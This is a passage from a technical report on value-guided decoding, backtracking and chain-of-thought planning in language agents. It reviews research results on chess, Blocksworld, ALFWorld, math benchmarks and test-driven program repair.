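A soft value calculated for a particular β can mislead an agent that takes the highest-scoring option. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with strings of zeros and ones that the base policy writes at random. In a version with 20 symbols, a string that begins with 1 has a reward of 0.5. A string that begins with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten symbols are all 0, and a reward of 0 otherwise.

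With β at about 0.08, starting with 1 has the higher soft value because so few of the other strings earn anything. An agent that takes the top score starts with 1 and earns 0.5. Beam search does the same unless it keeps more than 512 partial strings. An agent that tilts on the same values starts with 0 about a third of the time, then favours the zeros it needs, and averages a reward of 0.67. As β approaches zero, the soft value approaches the best achievable value, and taking the top score becomes safe.

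### Strong play from one-step rules

Research on games that predates today's language agents shows how well a one-step rule can perform. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) studied an extreme case in which the value estimates assume that the agent will act at random from the next step on. They collected 155 deterministic environments from Atari games, procedurally generated games and gridworlds, with episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and calculated these average values exactly for each environment.

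Always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy was optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104, but in only 15 of the other 51. In those 15, adding a few steps of lookahead to the random policy's values was enough to act optimally.

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a measure called the *effective horizon*, which is roughly the number of steps an agent must search exhaustively before random playouts become a good enough guide to the next action. In most of their environments, it is much shorter than the episode. They prove that the amount of experience needed to learn an optimal policy can grow exponentially with the effective horizon rather than with the length of the episode. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended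 the analysis to versions of the same 155 environments with random outcomes. PPO was again most likely to succeed where it was optimal to act on the random policy's values, either directly or after a few steps of further calculation.

A long episode therefore does not by itself require deep search. But the researchers could calculate exact values only by listing every state, more than 100 million of them in some environments. The one-step rule also requires the base policy to reach good outcomes often enough for the average to favor the actions that lead to them. In the left/right example, the base policy would have to pick the reward of 1 more than 10% of the time for the average to favor going right.

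#### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested learned values in chess, which has far too many positions to list. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the chance of winning after each legal move. To play, the program picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, without simulating any replies.

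In fast games on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, each of which required finding the entire sequence of correct moves. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in its training data, so memorization cannot explain the result.

The network's foresight came from Stockfish, a chess engine that uses search. Stockfish computed 15.3 billion training values at 50 milliseconds each, or almost 9,000 days of computation. The network was still weaker than Stockfish. In a tournament among programs, it was rated 2299, compared with 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had produced its training values.

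The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, two programs that learned by playing against themselves. Ruoss and colleagues ran each in three ways.

| | Policy network's preferred move | Highest value after one move | Tree search with 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

In both programs, choosing one step at a time by learned value beat following the policy network's own preference, but search added more than 400 rating points. With a gap that large, the standard rating formula predicts that the one-step player would score less than 10% against one that searches. Learned values can therefore make one-step play very strong and still leave a lot for lookahead to improve.

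A strong player may also not need a separate estimate of future value. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes BT4, a newer Leela network that plays at grandmaster level with its policy network alone. BT4 won all five of its games against a human player rated above 2100. It was trained on games played with tree search, so the results of that search became part of the base policy, in this report's terms.

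### Guiding language models with learned values

Zhou and colleagues tested value guidance on a language task where success depends on one early decision. The prompt describes a graph in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write the path to a given goal. With ordinary next-token training, the model learns to take a shortcut. It picks the first point at random and follows that path to its end, so with five paths it succeeds 20% of the time.

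The base policy nearly always reaches the goal from the right first point and never from a wrong one, so rollouts clearly distinguish good first choices from bad ones. Tilting on either average or soft values raised accuracy on new graphs to nearly 100%. Three methods that train the model's own weights after pre-training left accuracy at or below the shortcut's level. The researchers suggest that the shortcut is hard to unlearn once a model has it. A separate predictor avoids that difficulty because it can correct the first choice without changing the model.

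The gains in mathematical reasoning were smaller. A predictor with 1 billion parameters guided models with 8 billion parameters, one token at a time. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved with a single answer. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems.

| Problems and model | No guidance | Average values | Soft values |
|---|---|---|---|
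| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 |

Soft values beat average values by only 0.6 to 2.2 points, but average values moved the model two to three times as far from the base policy in KL divergence. The same small predictor also raised the MATH accuracy of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, from 60.6% to 63.1%, and a predictor with 3 billion parameters raised it to 64.1%.

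Choosing among complete answers helped more than token-by-token guidance, but it required generating more text. When the unguided 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 wrote eight answers to each MATH problem and the predictor picked the one it rated highest, accuracy was 54.0%. Taking the most common of the eight answers, without the predictor, gave 57.0%. Token-by-token guidance therefore improves a single answer with relatively little computation, but these results do not show that it makes a weak problem-solver strong.

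#### When rollouts include luck

These problems involve only text, so each choice has a known effect. An agent that uses websites or servers needs a different training target, because an average of exp(reward/β) over recorded episodes includes the environment's lucky responses as well as the base policy's choices. A predictor trained on that average learns the risk-seeking score that Levine warns against.

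Average values do not have this bias, because they weight lucky and unlucky responses by how often they occur. However, they assume that the base policy will make all later choices. Levine's corrected recursion avoids both problems, but to learn its scores, a developer needs enough data about what the environment does after each action, and a web agent may see a given page only once.

### Value estimates inside preference-trained models

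Rafailov and colleagues argue that some language models already contain a value function. They study *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the one people prefer more likely relative to the other, measured against a reference model. The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as a single choice, but they show that DPO can also be interpreted token by token.

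In the notation used here, with the reference model as the base policy, the perfectly trained model π* satisfies

$$\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the amount by which choosing *a* improves on the prospects in *s*. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can therefore compute this amount without a separate predictor. In the quick/prepare example, whole-episode tilting raises the probability of "prepare" from 0.5 to 0.795. The log of 0.795/0.5 is 0.464, which equals 0 + 2.356 − 1.892. Preparing earns nothing immediately, but we can tell from the trained model's probabilities that it is worth more than the average prospect.

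If a developer uses β times this log ratio as the immediate reward, every local normalizer equals 1, so immediate-reward tilting gives the same result as whole-episode tilting.

Part of the claim holds for any language model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, each reward function for text corresponds to one optimal set of soft values and vice versa, so any model's token probabilities are optimal for some reward, even if it is a strange one. Preference training is supposed to make that reward agree with people's judgements, and how well it does so depends on the data and training.

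The comparisons also cannot show when a reward arrived, because they depend only on each response's total reward. Moving reward from one token to an earlier one changes neither the preferences nor the optimal probabilities for the next token. A high log ratio at one token may therefore reflect immediate benefit, later benefit or both.

The implicit values can also guide search. Rafailov and colleagues prove that searching for likely responses under a DPO-trained model is equivalent to searching for high reward, and they report that a simple beam search improved on the model's ordinary output. Their proof assumes that each token has a fixed effect. If an agent's tools give random responses, a preference between two finished runs may partly reflect luck, which training would then credit to the agent's choices.

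### How small errors build up

Exact values avoid the computation required by rejection sampling, which can grow as 2ᴴ over H steps even if the tilt at most doubles the probability of any single choice. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every method that can check only the final reward needs computation that grows this fast.

But learned values contain errors, and step-by-step tilting uses a new estimate at every step. Rohatgi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a base policy that writes a, b or c with equal probability. The goal is to sample uniformly from the texts of H letters that contain no c. After h letters without a c, the exact value of the partial text is the chance that the remaining letters avoid c, which is (2/3)ᴴ⁻ʰ.

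Suppose the predictor is exact except that it overrates by 10% every text that ends in "a". The agent then writes "a" with probability 1.1/2.1, or 0.524, instead of 0.5. *Total variation distance* measures how far the output distribution is from the target. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any single event.

| Letters in the text | Total variation distance from the target |
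|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

The distance at first grows with the square root of the length. The surplus of a's grows in proportion to the length, while the random variation in their number grows only with the square root of the length, so the surplus eventually becomes too large to mistake for chance.

This agent still never writes a c, so it always achieves its goal, but the errors distort which successful texts it produces. Errors that favored letters leading to failure would also reduce its success. In general, if every score is within ε of the exact soft value, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the loss in KL-penalized reward by 2Hε, where H is the number of steps. With an error of 0.001 per score and 500 steps, the bound is 1, the entire range of a reward between 0 and 1. An actual predictor may do much better, especially if its errors tend to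 cancel.

#### An estimate that arrives one step late

A second example, which needs no gradual build-up, uses the earlier string of zeros and ones. Every 1 adds equally to the reward, and exact values make the agent write a 1 with probability 0.731. Suppose the predictor instead gives each text the exact value of that text without its last symbol. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the correct value.

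Both options for the agent's next symbol, 0 and 1, now have the same score, because the score depends only on the symbols before them. The tilt therefore has no effect, and the agent writes ones half the time. It gets none of the improvement that guidance could provide, even though the predictor correctly values every choice one step after the agent makes it.

Such delays can arise from ordinary training if some positions are harder to evaluate than others. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task in which the value at many positions depends on whether a count is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn, while later positions reveal the answer. If an agent were buying a train ticket, a comparable predictor would not detect a wrong date until after the agent had paid.

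#### Values that agree with one another

Errors do not build up in this way if the predictor is consistent, meaning that its estimate for a partial text equals the average of its estimates for the possible next texts, weighted by the base policy's probabilities. Here the predictor estimates the average of exp(total reward/β), before taking the log. A consistent predictor is the exact value function for some other target, so the agent samples that target correctly at every step.

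The predictor in the a/b/c example is inconsistent. The extra 10% for writing a raises the average estimate over the possible next letters by 5%, but the estimate for the present text doesn't account for this increase unless that text already ends in a.

If consistent estimates are always within a factor κ of the exact ones, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance by √(2 ln κ) for a text of any length. Without consistency, they have to multiply this bound by H. A value function defined by the ratio between a trained model and its base policy, as in DPO, is automatically consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues offer this as an explanation for earlier findings that implicit values guide text better than separately trained predictors.

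Consistency prevents mismatched estimates from adding further errors, but it is still difficult to train a model that is accurate over a long response. For an implicit value function, κ must cover the error in the probability of the complete text, which is the product of the errors at each token. If a trained model misjudges every token's probability by 1% in the same direction, the error over 1,000 tokens is a factor of about 21,000. The bound is then greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing.

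### Letting the agent take back a choice

Rohatgi and colleagues address inconsistent values by letting the agent erase what it has written. Their algorithm, VGB, moves around the tree of possible texts. On half of its turns it stays where it is, and on the rest it either adds a token or erases the last one. The weight for adding a token is its base probability times the estimated value of the longer text, and the weight for erasing is the estimated value of the current text.

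In the example with the late predictor, this rule uses information that step-by-step tilting leaves unused. When the agent is at a text in the middle of the string, it erases the last symbol with probability 0.65 if that symbol is a 0 and 0.41 if it is a 1. The agent still writes zeros and ones equally often, but it keeps more of the ones.

The weights also explain why errors at intermediate steps do not distort the final distribution. Let W(x) be the estimated value of a partial text x and P₀(x) its base probability. If the agent visits each text in proportion to P₀(x) times the total weight of its possible moves, the traffic between a text x and the longer text xa is the same in both directions:

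$$P_0(x)\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\,W(xa)=P_0(xa)\,W(xa)$$

The left side is the rate of adding a, and the right side is the rate of erasing it, so these visiting frequencies are stable. The only possible move from a complete text is to erase its last token, so its frequency is proportional to P₀ times W. If the developer uses the exact final reward to calculate W for complete texts, this is whole-episode tilting. Errors in the intermediate values affect how long the agent takes to reach these frequencies.

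The process can be slow because the number of moves in a single run grows with the square of the text's length. The agent also has to repeat any run that stops at an unfinished text, so the total grows with the cube of the length, although the researchers say a simple change would reduce this to the square. Even the square is a million moves for 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors, while ordinary generation takes 1,000 steps.

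#### Results on brackets, code and short sentences

In tests with trained predictors on the a/b/c task, VGB stayed closer to the target than step-by-step tilting, and its advantage grew with length. On the odd/even task, it found correct answers in less time, even counting the extra moves.

Rohatgi and colleagues also trained a small language model to complete strings of matching brackets, then gave it an opening of brackets that were rare in its training data. They compared VGB with methods that draw several blocks of symbols and select among them. When these methods used the language model about as much as VGB did, no setting they tried beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.

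When a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than step-by-step tilting did. Its error was 69.8 compared with 92.2, a difference of about two standard errors. The two methods were similar in the types of objects they used and in how many distinct tests they wrote. When the task was to write 32-token sentences without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's output more coherent.

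These experiments support the mechanism, but they use small models and short texts. They mostly measure whether the agent produces the right variety of answers, and an agent pursuing a single goal may not need much variety.

#### Where the estimates have to be accurate

Backtracking cannot make up for a predictor that is wrong about the texts the target favors. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which the target puts most of its probability on one string, with a first half of all zeros and a particular second half. The base policy writes that first half so rarely that a predictor can be wrong about everything after it and still have a tiny average error on the base policy's texts, about one in a million for strings of 40 symbols. Such a predictor contains no information about the right second half, so no method can find that half from the predictor and base policy alone.

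Their guarantee for average errors therefore uses accuracy measured on texts from the target distribution, which a developer cannot sample directly before solving the problem. Zhou and colleagues partly address this by collecting examples from the guided agent, so that each round of training moves the data closer to the situations the agent will reach. Their method can still miss a good strategy if neither the base policy nor the guided agent ever finds its first part.

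Backtracking, like rejection sampling, works only while the agent can still undo its actions. A predictor that detects mistakes one step late can therefore help with a draft command but not with a completed payment.

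## Does planning in chain-of-thought bring the future into the present choice?

Many agents write out some reasoning before each action, and there they can compare what would follow each option. That comparison is then in the context when the scorer rates the action, and it stays there to guide later actions. A one-step rule could therefore support a long plan without any estimate of future reward, because the foresight would come from the scorer's input instead of from a learned value estimate in the score.

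### A plan changes which action looks sensible

In the ticket example, going to payment scored 1 and opening the calendar scored 0. Suppose the agent now writes a thought before acting: "The wedding date is in the user's calendar and this fare is non-refundable. Open the calendar, pick a train for that day, then pay." The scorer gives 1 to any action that is a sensible next step given everything written so far, and 0 to any other.

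Opening the calendar now scores 1 and paying scores 0. Even if the plan left the base probabilities at 0.5 each, a tilt with β = 1 would give the calendar a probability of 0.731, up from 0.269. In practice, the plan also raises the calendar's base probability, because language models tend to continue a text consistently. The scorer still looks no further ahead, but it now checks the action against text that contains a plan.

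The same rule would favor paying if the agent had written, "Fares are rising, so pay first and check the date afterwards." A scorer that only checks whether an action fits the plan adds no foresight beyond what the plan already contains.

*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a planner moves labelled blocks one at a time. The goal was to put block b3 on block b16, but b3 started with seven blocks on top of it and b16 with three. Before answering, Gemini 3 Pro listed both sets of obstacles in its written reasoning, then the steps in order: clear b3, clear b16, pick up b3 and stack it on b16.

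The first move lifts b37 off b14, and the goal mentions neither block. The shortest solution has 22 actions, and only the last one makes the goal true, so a scorer that rewards reaching the goal gives nothing to the first 21. A scorer that checks each action against the written list can reward all 22. (Google's interface returns only a summary of the model's reasoning, so the trace shows the outline of the plan and not all the work behind it.)

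### Tokens, thoughts and actions

Whether a tilt can favor writing a plan depends on what counts as a step. Suppose the ticket agent writes one of two thoughts before it acts. With probability 0.2 it writes a plan to check the date, and with probability 0.8 it writes that it has found a train and can pay. The agent opens the calendar with probability 0.9 after the plan and 0.1 after the other thought. This time the scorer gives a reward of 1 for opening the calendar, whichever thought came first, and 0 for going to payment. The reward arrives only after the action, and β is 0.5.

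| What the developer tilts | Chance of writing the plan | Chance of opening the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base policy) | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Each token, with the reward on the last token of the command | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Thought and action as separate steps | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Thought and action together as one step | 0.51 | 0.72 |

In the token row, the agent's commands are calendar.open() and payment.open(). The first word determines which command the agent uses, but the reward comes at the closing bracket, where the agent has only one way to continue. The local normalizer therefore cancels the reward completely. If the commands were "open calendar" and "open payment", the last word would determine the command, and the result would match the row below.

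When thought and action are separate steps, the thought receives no reward, so the tilt changes only the action. When they form a single step, the reward for the action also counts toward the thought that led to it, so the agent writes the plan two and a half times as often. This is whole-episode tilting for an episode that ends with the action, but it still doesn't account for anything that happens afterwards, such as whether the ticket turns out to be valid.

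Scoring thoughts separately can also do harm. Suppose the developer adds a reward of 1 for a thought that sounds close to completing the purchase, and keeps thought and action as separate steps. The chance that the agent writes the plan falls to 0.03, and the chance that it opens the calendar falls from 0.56 to 0.47.

### Weighting the next step by simulated futures

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Myopic Generation of Language Models for Reasoning and Planning*, argue that ordinary generation is short-sighted even when a model reasons in writing. In their method, *predictive decoding*, the model writes K possible continuations, each several steps long, and computes the probability it assigns to each. It samples one with weight exp(P/τ), where P is that probability and τ plays the role of β, then takes only the first step of that continuation and repeats the process. Each simulated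 step is a line of a solution or a whole action, whereas earlier lookahead methods typically simulated a few tokens.

With many continuations, the chance of taking step *a* approaches

$$p(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{P/\tau}\,\middle|\,s,a\right]$$

where the average is over continuations that begin with *a*. This is a tilt whose score comes from simulated futures. The formula in the paper averages P before taking the exponential, but the published procedure weights continuations one by one, which gives the version above.

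The difference matters for agents because the model must also imagine how the environment responds. An average of exponentials gives extra weight to lucky responses, which is the error Levine describes. Ma and colleagues saw a related problem in ALFWorld, a simulated household, where a model looking for an apple imagined one in a fridge that had none. When the model misrated a step, it was usually too optimistic.

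#### How short-sighted ordinary generation is

One study measured short-sightedness by comparing the answer that Llama 3 8B produced one step at a time with the most probable answer that beam search or predictive decoding could find. It called the model's answer myopic if the other answer was more probable by over 0.01. On this measure, 63% of answers to school arithmetic problems (GSM8K) and 59% of answers to competition problems (MATH) were myopic. Among wrong answers, the rates were higher, at 77% and 62%.

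But more than half of the correct answers were also myopic. The test detects whether a model missed a text to which it assigns a higher probability, which is again the gap between local and global decoding. It doesn't show whether the model considered the consequences of a step.

A second experiment is more informative about early mistakes. On GSM8K, the model scored solutions that had just gone wrong about the same as correct ones, and the difference became clear only a few steps later. In ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 Turbo's ratings of unfinished runs correlated at just 0.13 with human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.29 when the model first imagined the next few steps, and to 0.52 when the real simulator supplied the results of those steps. Lookahead therefore helped, but much of the benefit was lost because the model predicted its environment poorly.

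#### Results for agents

The table shows the percentage of tasks completed within 20 actions in ALFWorld and in a set of planning games. "Act" is ReAct without the written reasoning.

| Method | ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 | Games, GPT-3.5 | ALFWorld, Llama 3.1 70B | Games, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 6.7 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 35.0 |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 3.3 | 18.7 | 18.3 |
| Hand-written reward, no lookahead | 7.5 | 6.7 | – | – |
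| Same reward, six steps of lookahead | 13.4 | 8.3 | – | – |
| Predictive decoding, model's own score | 14.9 | 11.7 | 44.0 | 38.3 |

The two rows with a hand-written reward come close to a direct test of immediate-reward tilting on whole actions. The reward usually changes only after several actions, so tilting on it without lookahead raised success in ALFWorld by less than one percentage point. Six steps of lookahead with the same reward added another 5.9 points.

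Written thoughts helped these models little. In ALFWorld, ReAct performed about as well as Act, but with Llama it completed only about half as many games as Act did. In one run with GPT-3.5, the task was to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The agent picked up a cellphone from a shelf and, because it could carry only one object, got stuck when it later found the bowl. Picking up an object from a shelf is a natural next step in a household task, but here it kept the agent from reaching its goal.

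Predictive decoding more than doubled Llama's success in ALFWorld, but used 4.6 times as much computation as ReAct. How far ahead the model needed to look depended on the task. On GSM8K, one step of foresight raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 71.3% to 77.0%, and six steps raised it to 78.5%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, one step raised accuracy only from 44.3% to 45.1%, while six steps raised it to 57.3%.

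These results show that older models often lacked foresight that simulation could supply. They all date from before developers routinely used reinforcement learning to train models on long written reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about models with such training.

### Preparing for words not yet written

A model could also prepare for later text without writing a plan. Researchers study this by examining the model's *hidden states*, the internal values it calculates at each position in a text. They can often predict later tokens from these values, but this has two possible explanations.

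Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways a model's earlier calculations can help it predict later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model calculates something now only because it will be useful at a later position. With *breadcrumbs*, the information that helps predict the next token happens to be useful later too. To separate the two, they trained models so that errors at later positions could not adjust the calculations at earlier ones. This form of myopic training removes any incentive to pre-cache.

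Myopic training raised a small GPT-2 model's average prediction error from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had an error of 5.33, so myopic training lost only about 6% of the benefit of context. Most of what GPT-2 carried forward was therefore breadcrumbs, which are features computed to predict the next token that also help predict later ones.

The result was different in an artificial task that required a sum of ten calculations on earlier inputs, too many to do well at the last moment. Ordinary models learned to do each calculation in advance and had almost no error, while myopic models did little better than always answering zero. Wu and colleagues also found that pre-caching mattered more in larger language models, up to the largest they tested (2.8 billion parameters). But *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*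 (2026) reports that in Gemma 2, pre-cached features contributed less to predicting later tokens than features that served the current prediction, which again favors the breadcrumbs hypothesis.

#### Choosing the rhyme first

The best-known evidence of internal planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". According to *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line.

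The researchers then intervened to see whether the model was using these representations. According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the model originally wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", and in "jaguar" when they suppressed the feature for words that rhyme with "it".

Interventions matter because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly with a stricter test, which counts a hidden state as an active planning site only if replacing it with one from a run with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output toward that rhyme.

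If a model chooses "rabbit" as an ending, it also has to choose earlier words that lead up to it. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this backward planning and reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. How far ahead models plan internally seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that planning covered mainly the next few tokens when models generated strings from a grammar, but extended much further when they had to find a path through a graph.

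A token-by-token tilt can therefore act on a model that is already preparing for the end of a line, but a line is much shorter than an episode with hundreds of actions. Written plans can guide choices over longer spans because the model can reread them at every later token.

### How long a plan reasoning models can write

Early studies found that language models couldn't reliably solve even simple planning puzzles. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested newer models on 360 tasks from eight kinds of planning problem, such as elevator control and package delivery. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a program checked every plan.

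GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program. Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one had 1,729. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152 and GPT-4.1 to zero.

Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5 probably outperformed GPT-4.1 because it was trained to reason. The two models may differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of that training. The models did best in domains with repetitive patterns of action. In Sokoban, where pushing a box into the wrong place can make a puzzle unsolvable, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 tasks, while the best conventional planner solved 22.

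#### Success by plan length

Bohnet and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld tasks of increasing length. In one series, the number of towers, their height and the number of goal blocks grew together. In the other, the model had to uncover a single block in ever taller towers.

| Length of the shortest plan | Everything grows | Only the towers get taller |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 300 steps | 14 of 14 solved | 8 of 8 solved |
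| 301 to 600 steps | 2 of 4 | 4 of 7 |
| More than 600 steps | 0 of 15 | 1 of 33 |

In the first series, the model solved all 15 tasks of up to 422 steps, each with the shortest possible plan. Together these plans contain 2,252 steps, which suggests an error rate of at most about one in 750 steps. At that rate, the model would probably have solved some of the longer tasks too, so something besides occasional errors must have gone wrong as the plans grew.

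The researchers suspect the model can work through only a limited amount in its reasoning. Successful runs used about 47 tokens of reasoning per step of the plan, and failures clustered where the reasoning was longest. But length can't be the only cause, because the model solved six of the 15 longest tasks when the researchers restated them as abstract graphs.

A long plan also doesn't always require much foresight. In these two series, a simple procedure gives the shortest solution: find each goal block, clear what is on top of it, and stack the goal blocks in order. Bohnet and colleagues also tested tasks with two goal blocks in each tower, where the best solution had to alternate between towers. The model found a valid plan for 18 of these 50 tasks and the shortest plan for only five. Many of its valid plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The model apparently kept using a good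 procedure it had learned, even where a better one existed.

#### A corridor with one box

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) found much earlier failures in a simpler-looking task. A player had to push one box along a straight corridor to a goal at the other end. DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120b became much less reliable when the solution took more than 25 to 30 moves. Many of the longer attempts repeated the same action or line of reasoning until they ran out of tokens.

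The researchers attribute the decline to small errors that compound. A model that tracks its position correctly on 99% of moves would succeed in 78% of 25-move corridors but only 37% of 100-move corridors. Most mistakes came from miscounting the corridor's length. Access to a conventional planning program helped GPT-5 mini only modestly, because the model often gave the program the wrong length.

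This failure is therefore mainly one of counting and keeping track, and Monti and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to richer planning problems. In Blocksworld, each block has its own name, so a model can look up the next obstacle without counting identical squares. This and the use of different models probably explain part of the difference.

Errors also compound in very short plans. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026), Qwen3-VL-32B predicted one step correctly 74% of the time, two steps 61% of the time and three steps 45% of the time. The two- and three-step results are only slightly better than the 55% and 41% that independent errors would give.

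Results also vary widely between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of tasks from an established planning benchmark without help, while GPT-5 mini averaged 77%. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where agents choose from a very large set of tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77% of tasks in about 20 turns each, and most other models solved fewer than 60%.

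### Can a chain of plausible steps be a plan?

Wang and colleagues are right that chain-of-thought only ever adds whichever step looks plausible next, but this doesn't support their conclusion that planning "cannot be reduced to step-wise reasoning". A program also runs one instruction at a time, and those instructions can carry out a search. "If I pay now, the ticket may be for the wrong day" is a plausible next sentence, and once the agent has written it, the agent can use it to reject paying. In the Blocksworld trace, each line of reasoning follows naturally from the last, and together they establish which blocks are in the way before the first move.

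The answer depends on why the model finds a step plausible. A model trained only to imitate text finds a step plausible when it resembles what people tend to write next. Outcome-based training raises the probability of steps that came before success. If that training uses a KL penalty and reaches its optimum, the token-level result of Rafailov and colleagues applies, and the trained model finds a step plausible partly because of where it leads.

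The evidence fits this account reasonably well. Writing out thoughts barely helped GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 in ALFWorld, but newer models trained to reason write valid plans hundreds of steps long. In Wang and colleagues' ALFWorld comparison, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting did about as well as their lookahead planner.

The objection is stronger where training hasn't prepared the model for the task. The model can still produce a confident next step in an unfamiliar situation, but that step may not be useful. The loops in the corridor task and the overlong plans for shared towers both show a model continuing plausibly without finding a better alternative.

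### What the tilt adds to a written plan

When a written plan lets a short-sighted score guide an agent toward a long-range goal, the foresight comes from the base policy that wrote the plan. The tilt can make the agent follow the plan more reliably, and it can also make such plans more common if the developer scores thoughts and actions together.

Suppose a task needs five preparatory actions in a row, and the developer tilts only the agent's actions, not its written plan. With a plan, the agent takes each preparatory action with probability 0.9. The scorer gives 1 to the next action in the plan and 0 to anything else, which raises that probability to 0.961 at β = 1. Without a plan, the agent takes each preparatory action with probability 0.5. Because no plan calls for preparation, the scorer gives the 1 to the alternative, which lowers the probability to 0.269.

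| Share of episodes in which the agent writes a plan | Success under the base policy | Success with the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 0.14% |
| 20% | 14% | 16% |
| 90% | 53% | 74% |

With the same scorer and the same β, the tilt makes success about 22 times less likely for an agent that never plans and 1.4 times more likely for one that plans in 90% of episodes. For the agent that plans, this adds 0.32 nats of optimization power towards the goal. Raising the share of episodes with a plan from 20% to 90% adds 1.32 nats without the tilt.

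The calculation assumes that the plan is good. If the plan leads to the wrong outcome, the tilt makes the agent more likely to follow the plan anyway, and a scorer that rates only whether the next action is sensible given the text cannot detect the error.

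## Does feedback from the environment build progress faster than errors accumulate?

The environment may reveal a faulty plan that the scorer misses. Once the booking site has warned the ticket agent about the travel date, changing the date looks like a sensible next step, even if the agent didn't foresee the problem. The third reply to the charge of short-sightedness, which builds on cases like this, is that an agent can reach a distant goal without looking ahead if the environment stores the agent's progress and shows what to fix.

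However, mistakes also persist in the environment and in the agent's own transcript. Whether a long run makes net progress depends on how quickly the agent advances, how many errors it can repair, and whether the feedback is correct.

### Propose, test and keep if better

Suppose an agent has to repair a program with 20 failing tests. It proposes an edit, runs the tests, and reverts the edit unless more tests pass than before. Assume each edit fixes one test with probability 0.2, breaks a passing one with probability 0.3, and otherwise changes no test results.

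The agent needs 100 edits on average to pass all 20 tests. If it couldn't keep partial results and had to write 20 successful edits in a row, its chance of success would be about one in 95 trillion. Because the files save its progress, the agent never has to repeat a success, so the attempts it needs for each test add up instead of multiplying.

A developer can tilt the agent's choice to keep or undo an edit, using the change in the number of passing tests as the immediate reward. An agent that kept half its edits at random would make no lasting progress, because its edits break more tests than they fix. With β = 1, the tilted agent keeps 73% of the edits that fix a test and 27% of those that break one. The program then gains about 0.07 passing tests per edit, and all 20 tests pass after roughly 290 edits.

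The rewards in this loop add up to the number of tests the final program passes, so immediate reward agrees with the long-range goal as long as the tests measure what the developer wants. The score is as short-sighted as before, but the test suite now gives a useful reward after every edit.

#### Where the loop stalls

Now suppose the program passes 16 tests, and the last four require it to store times in a different format. Five files use the old format. Changing the first file breaks six tests because the other four files can no longer read its output. Those tests pass again only when all five files use the same format.

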